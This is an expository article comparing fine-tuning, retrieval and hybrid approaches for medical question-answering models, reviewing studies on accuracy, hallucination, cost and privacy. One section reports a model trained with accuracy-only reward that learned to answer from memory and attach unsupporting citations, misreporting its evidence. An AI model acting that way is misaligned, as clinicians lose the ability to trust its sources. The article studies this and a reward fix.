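The average answer shrank from 562 words to 105 after fine-tuning. Retrieval alone shortened answers almost as much, so the instructions or the style of the source material probably caused much of the reduction. Clinicians rated the short answers more complete, at 4.5 out of 5 compared with 3.9. However, the short answers were harder to read. The fine-tuned model wrote at an eleventh-grade level, two grades above Gemini alone and well above the sixth- to eighth-grade level that American health bodies recommend for patients.

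Hallucination scores also fell, from 2.3 to 1.3 on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). The 30 off-topic questions could explain most of this drop. If the judge gave Gemini's answers to them the worst score because the reference answers were refusals, that would account for 0.8 points. The paper doesn't give separate hallucination scores for the clinical questions.

The clinicians may not have been fully blind to which system wrote each answer, because a 500-word answer is easy to tell from a 100-word one and the three adapted systems repeated the same stock phrases. The clinicians also agreed with each other less often about the fine-tuned model's answers than about those of Gemini alone.

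### Several searches per question in radiology

The Mayo Clinic system and Buskila's both searched once per question. *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) compared a single search with a multi-step procedure on 104 multiple-choice questions. It is the preprint of *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, the study in which a radiologist found the retrieved text relevant for only 48 questions.

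In the multi-step procedure, Mistral Large, a general-purpose model, first reduces the question to its main clinical concepts. The software then searches Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, separately for each answer option and searches again if it finds too little. GPT-4o-mini writes a report on the evidence for and against each option, and the report goes into the prompt of the model being tested.

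Four of the 25 models were medically fine-tuned, two versions each of MedGemma and Med42. They averaged 67% accuracy both without documents and with a single search, and 75% with the multi-step reports. This gain is unlikely to be chance (P = 0.001), although none of the four models improved significantly on its own. On 65 further questions from a Munich board exam, the fine-tuned models' gain was not significant (P = 0.24).

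The 25 models include two matched pairs, which allow a two-by-two comparison that Wind and colleagues don't discuss. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 104.

| Model | No documents | Single search | Multi-step reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 48 | 55 | 64 |
| MedGemma 4B | 58 | 54 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68 | 69 | 79 |
| MedGemma 27B | 74 | 78 | 84 |

Across both model sizes, medical training added 16 correct answers without documents and 10 with the multi-step reports. The reports added 27 for the general models and 21 for the medical ones. Using both methods added 37, six fewer than the sum of the separate gains (16 and 27), which is a small overlap for this many questions. With a single search, the 4-billion-weight pair repeated the pattern Buskila found, where retrieval slightly helped Gemma and slightly hurt MedGemma.

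Some of the gain from the multi-step procedure may not come from the documents. Every model received the same reports, written by GPT-4o-mini, so a model with 4 billion weights was using the work of a stronger model that had already assessed each option. The procedure also needs a list of options to research, which the doctor who asks about a woman on warfarin does not provide.

The reports did contain useful information. A radiologist on the research team answered 51% of the questions unaided and 68% with the reports at hand.

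Wind and colleagues also counted wrong answers on the 48 questions with relevant text, which they called hallucinations. They put the rate at about 9% of all 104 questions, but it is about 20% of the 48 questions where such an error was possible. MedGemma 4B made 18 of these errors and Gemma 3 4B made 21, while the 27B versions made 3 and 7 respectively. Medical training may have helped the models use the evidence, but the differences are too small to be sure.

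### Five small models and the overlap of words

In *Medical LLMs*, Pingua, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) found that retrieval beat fine-tuning for most models, the opposite of Buskila's ranking. They fine-tuned five small general-purpose models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for a single pass on MedQuAD, a set of 47,457 medical questions and answers from the US National Institutes of Health and similar sources. They then tested three versions of each model on 75 questions: one fine-tuned, one with retrieval, and one with both.

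None of the 14 measures tests whether an answer is medically correct. Eight only count the words or word sequences that an answer shares with the reference answer: BLEU, GLEU, three versions of ROUGE, and word-level precision, recall and F1. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches. The other five (three versions of BERTScore and two sentence-similarity scores) compare numerical representations of the two texts, so a paraphrase can score well.

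BLEU, which counts shared words, probably favored retrieval in this experiment because the researchers built the searchable database from the training data. A model with retrieval could copy phrases from that data, while a fine-tuned model had to recall them after one training pass. For Llama, BLEU was 0.025 with fine-tuning and 0.163 with retrieval. A similarity score designed to detect negation differed much less, at 0.816 with fine-tuning and 0.898 with retrieval. For Gemma-2-9B, BLEU was higher with retrieval, but the similarity score was higher with fine-tuning (0.857 versus 0.819).

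The experiment's main comparison also leaves out a model with neither fine-tuning nor retrieval, so it is unclear from the published scores whether retrieval came out ahead because it helped or because fine-tuning made the model worse.

### Putting passages into the training examples

A hybrid system usually combines a fine-tuned model with a search system that developers prepared separately. The model is trained on questions and answers without retrieved passages. In retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, the developer runs the search for each training question, adds the retrieved passages to the input and keeps the reference answer as the output. The model then learns to draw its answer from the passages. An imperfect search will also return some irrelevant passages, which the model can learn to ignore.

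In the warfarin case, the input would contain the doctor's question, the drug-label warning and perhaps the irrelevant passage on children's ear infections. The output would be the pharmacist's advice.

Hassan, Karim and colleagues (2025) trained adapters this way for two older general-purpose models in *Optimizing Medical Question-Answering Systems*, using about 15,000 questions with passages.

| Model | Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with retrieval |
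|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | PubMedQA | 55.4% | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | MedMCQA | 47.2% | 56.8% | 64.3% |
| Falcon 40B | PubMedQA | 52.1% | 61.2% | 68.9% |
| Falcon 40B | MedMCQA | 44.8% | 53.5% | 61.7% |

The table has no column for the original model with retrieval, so we can't tell whether the training taught the models to use passages or whether the passages would have helped just as much without the training. The middle column may also understate how well ordinary fine-tuning works, because those models trained with passages and then answered without them. On PubMedQA, the search could return the study that the question is about, since the documents included PubMed abstracts.

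Two medical professionals checked 100 answers and found factual errors in 35% without retrieval and 14% with it. The most common remaining errors were misread statistics. Only 42% of the answers gave a clear source, even though the instructions asked for one.

### Rewarding a model for searching

Reinforcement learning can also teach the model when and what to search. The model writes some reasoning and then a search query. Software runs the search and inserts the results into the text, and the model continues writing. After a few rounds, it gives an answer and receives a reward. *TrustMed-RL* (2026), for example, allows three searches per case, with three passages each. Training updates the model only on the tokens it wrote, not on the inserted passages.

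Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its citations less reliable. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B to search by supervised fine-tuning, then applied reinforcement learning with this kind of reward. Average accuracy on four medical tests rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but over the same training the share of claims that had no citation, or cited a passage that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had apparently learned to answer from memory and add a citation afterwards. As an illustration, the paper describes a system that reads a guideline and correctly recommends a heart drug, but says the drug cuts events by 38% when the trial found 14%.

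Chen and colleagues then changed the reward so that a correct answer counts only if its evidence holds up. In simplified form,

$$R = g\,r_{\text{acc}} + \lambda\,r_{\text{faith}} + \text{terms for the quality and number of searches}.$$

$r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A separate small model estimates how well the cited passages support each claim, and $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average of these estimates if every claim passes a threshold. If any claim fails, $g$ changes from 1 to 0 and $r_{\text{faith}}$ becomes a penalty. An answer with the right diagnosis, four supported claims and one invented number therefore gets no reward for the diagnosis. The number of searches is penalized because a model could otherwise collect dozens of passages and cite them all in case one fits.

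With this reward, unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, while accuracy stayed about the same at 75.1%. An exam score would not have shown that claims from the version without this reward were nearly seven times as likely to lack support. GPT-5.5 counted the unsupported claims using much the same definition of support as the reward, so the trained model may have learned that definition in particular. But its claims also came closer to lists of evidence that physicians had written for 800 questions.

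Chen and colleagues also tested UltraMedical and the Llama-3.1-8B assistant it came from, both with ordinary retrieval from the same documents. UltraMedical averaged 72.4% and Llama 59.6%, so medical training clearly still helped a lot on exam questions when both models could look things up. However, UltraMedical also gave unsafe answers to most of the dangerous questions in MedHarm.

### A search-trained model away from home

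Training a model to search doesn't guarantee that the skill carries over to new kinds of cases. Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *C-MIG*, also at first reward the model for a correct diagnosis, but they add credit for the steps on the way. After each search the model summarizes what it found. A frozen copy of the original model then measures how much the summary $s$ helps it predict the correct diagnosis $a$, which has $L$ tokens, for a patient question $q$:

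$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{P(a_l \mid q, s, a_1,\ldots,a_{l-1})}{P(a_l \mid q, a_1,\ldots,a_{l-1})}.$$

If the summary raises the probability of each token from 0.2 to 0.5, $\Delta$ is 0.92. If the summary doesn't help, $\Delta$ is zero or negative and the summary gets no reward. A similar calculation rewards each search for improving on the previous one. Unlike checking for the exact name of the disease, this method gives some credit to a search that finds "allergic sinusitis" when the answer is "allergic rhinitis".

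Miao and colleagues trained on MedDDx-Plus, a set of symptom descriptions with standard diagnoses, and tested on that set and three others. The table shows how often a model's answer exactly matched the reference diagnosis.

| Model | MedDDx-Plus | MedQA | MedXpertQA | Fourth set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to search | 60.8% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 11.4% |
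| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 20.0% | 23.0% | 9.5% |

The small trained model beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger general-purpose model, by almost 40 points on the kind of case it had trained on, but clearly lost to it on two of the three outside test sets. Much of its gain on familiar cases must come from learning which diagnoses the training set contains and how it spells them, as with MINT and its list of 528 diseases. The model could look up any disease, but that did not remove the problem.

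### Thirty-five studies and one with a low risk of bias

The broadest overview, a September 2026 review by Patel and colleagues, found that results varied by task. Fine-tuning did best on narrow classification with plenty of labeled examples. In one study, a small Japanese language model identified new strokes from radiology reports with an average sensitivity of 0.918, taking about a tenth of a second per patient.

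Retrieval did best on questions that a guideline answers. A system that searched urology guidelines agreed with them on prostate cancer blood tests 95.5% of the time, compared with 62.3% for junior doctors working from memory and 74.1% for junior doctors who could consult documents. Hybrid systems did best on complex tasks that combine records, images and guidelines. One that read dental X-rays for a bone disease of the jaw scored 96.0%, compared with 88.4% for junior surgeons and 99.6% for senior ones.

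This is sensible advice, but the review can't establish it. Most of the 35 studies tested one method on tasks that seemed to suit it, so the pattern partly reflects what researchers chose to try. Very few tested both methods on the same task. The review also uses "hybrid" loosely. One system in that group, a liver cancer assistant, combined image analysis, retrieval and a structured prompt, and the review's description mentions no fine-tuning.

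Changing the prompt alone shifted scores about as much as fine-tuning or retrieval did. In a study of antibiotics before dental work, a short instruction to act as an expert raised average accuracy across seven models from 83.6% to 90.0%. This 6.4-point gain is about as large as MedGemma's lead over Gemma in Buskila's test. Researchers who rewrite the prompt when they add retrieval or fine-tuning, as the Mayo Clinic team did, can easily credit a gain to the wrong change.

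Patel and colleagues rated the 35 studies with PROBAST+AI, a checklist that covers the choice of participants and data, the handling of inputs, the definition of outcomes and the analysis. They judged 25 studies to be at high risk of bias and only one at low risk in every area. The risk was unclear for the other 9 because the papers left out key details. Twenty-two studies were computer benchmark tests, and only 4 collected their data prospectively. The reviewers didn't formally assess whether studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They ask readers to take the findings as showing the direction of benefit and not its size, which seems right, though even the direction is doubtful for a task on which only one method has been tested.

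### Money and time

Fine-tuning costs most at the start, and the expensive part is preparing the cases. Two experts had to write the Mayo Clinic team's 600 answers. Computing is now cheap for small jobs. The Mayo Clinic team's adapter took 30 to 45 minutes to train on Google's servers. Pingua and colleagues needed between 75 minutes and a little over three hours per model, and about 2.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity for all five. Hassan and colleagues needed longer, about 48 hours on four data-center graphics processors.

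Retrieval costs less to set up than fine-tuning but more to run. The Mayo Clinic system put up to 20 passages of 2,048 tokens each in a prompt, about 41,000 tokens in total. At a hypothetical price of 30 cents per million tokens, the passages for 100,000 questions would cost about $1,200 at that length. A fine-tuned model that reads only the question avoids nearly all of that cost. Very large collections also need a large index. The *TrustMed-RL* index covers 29.65 million passages, nearly all PubMed abstracts, and takes up about 130 gigabytes.

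Repeated searching adds more delay than anything else. In the radiology study, it raised the average time per question from 54 seconds to 324. The 8-billion-parameter Med42 went from 1.4 seconds to 108, and Qwen3-235B took over 28 minutes per question and got one more of the 104 questions right. A radiologist with a difficult scan might accept a two-minute wait, but a system that slow would be useless to a nurse on a telephone line.

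A hybrid system has the drawbacks of both methods, and adding a new document is not enough to update it. Until someone retrains the model, a revised guideline in the prompt may contradict what the model learned from the hospital's own cases.

### Patient data and sources

A model fine-tuned on real patient records may retain some of their information in its weights. A hospital can't easily remove one patient's information from a trained model, as it could from a searchable database. The Mayo Clinic team avoided the problem by training on invented questions. Retrieval from guidelines needs no patient records, but each query describes a patient. The radiology procedure, for instance, sends search terms to an outside website and the evidence to GPT-4o-mini, which runs on OpenAI's computers.

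Running everything inside the hospital avoids these transfers with either method. This usually means using a small model, and small models can benefit most from adaptation. Patel and colleagues describe several recent systems of this kind, and a skin cancer system that hospitals trained jointly while each kept its images on its own machines.

Traceability is the clearest advantage of retrieval, since a fine-tuned model can't point to the training case behind its advice. But the retrieved passage isn't always the basis for the answer. In the radiology study, 37% of all answers were correct even though the radiologist had judged the retrieved text irrelevant or partly wrong. The models presumably answered those questions from their weights. Opening the sources would have done little to help a doctor tell those correct answers from wrong ones.
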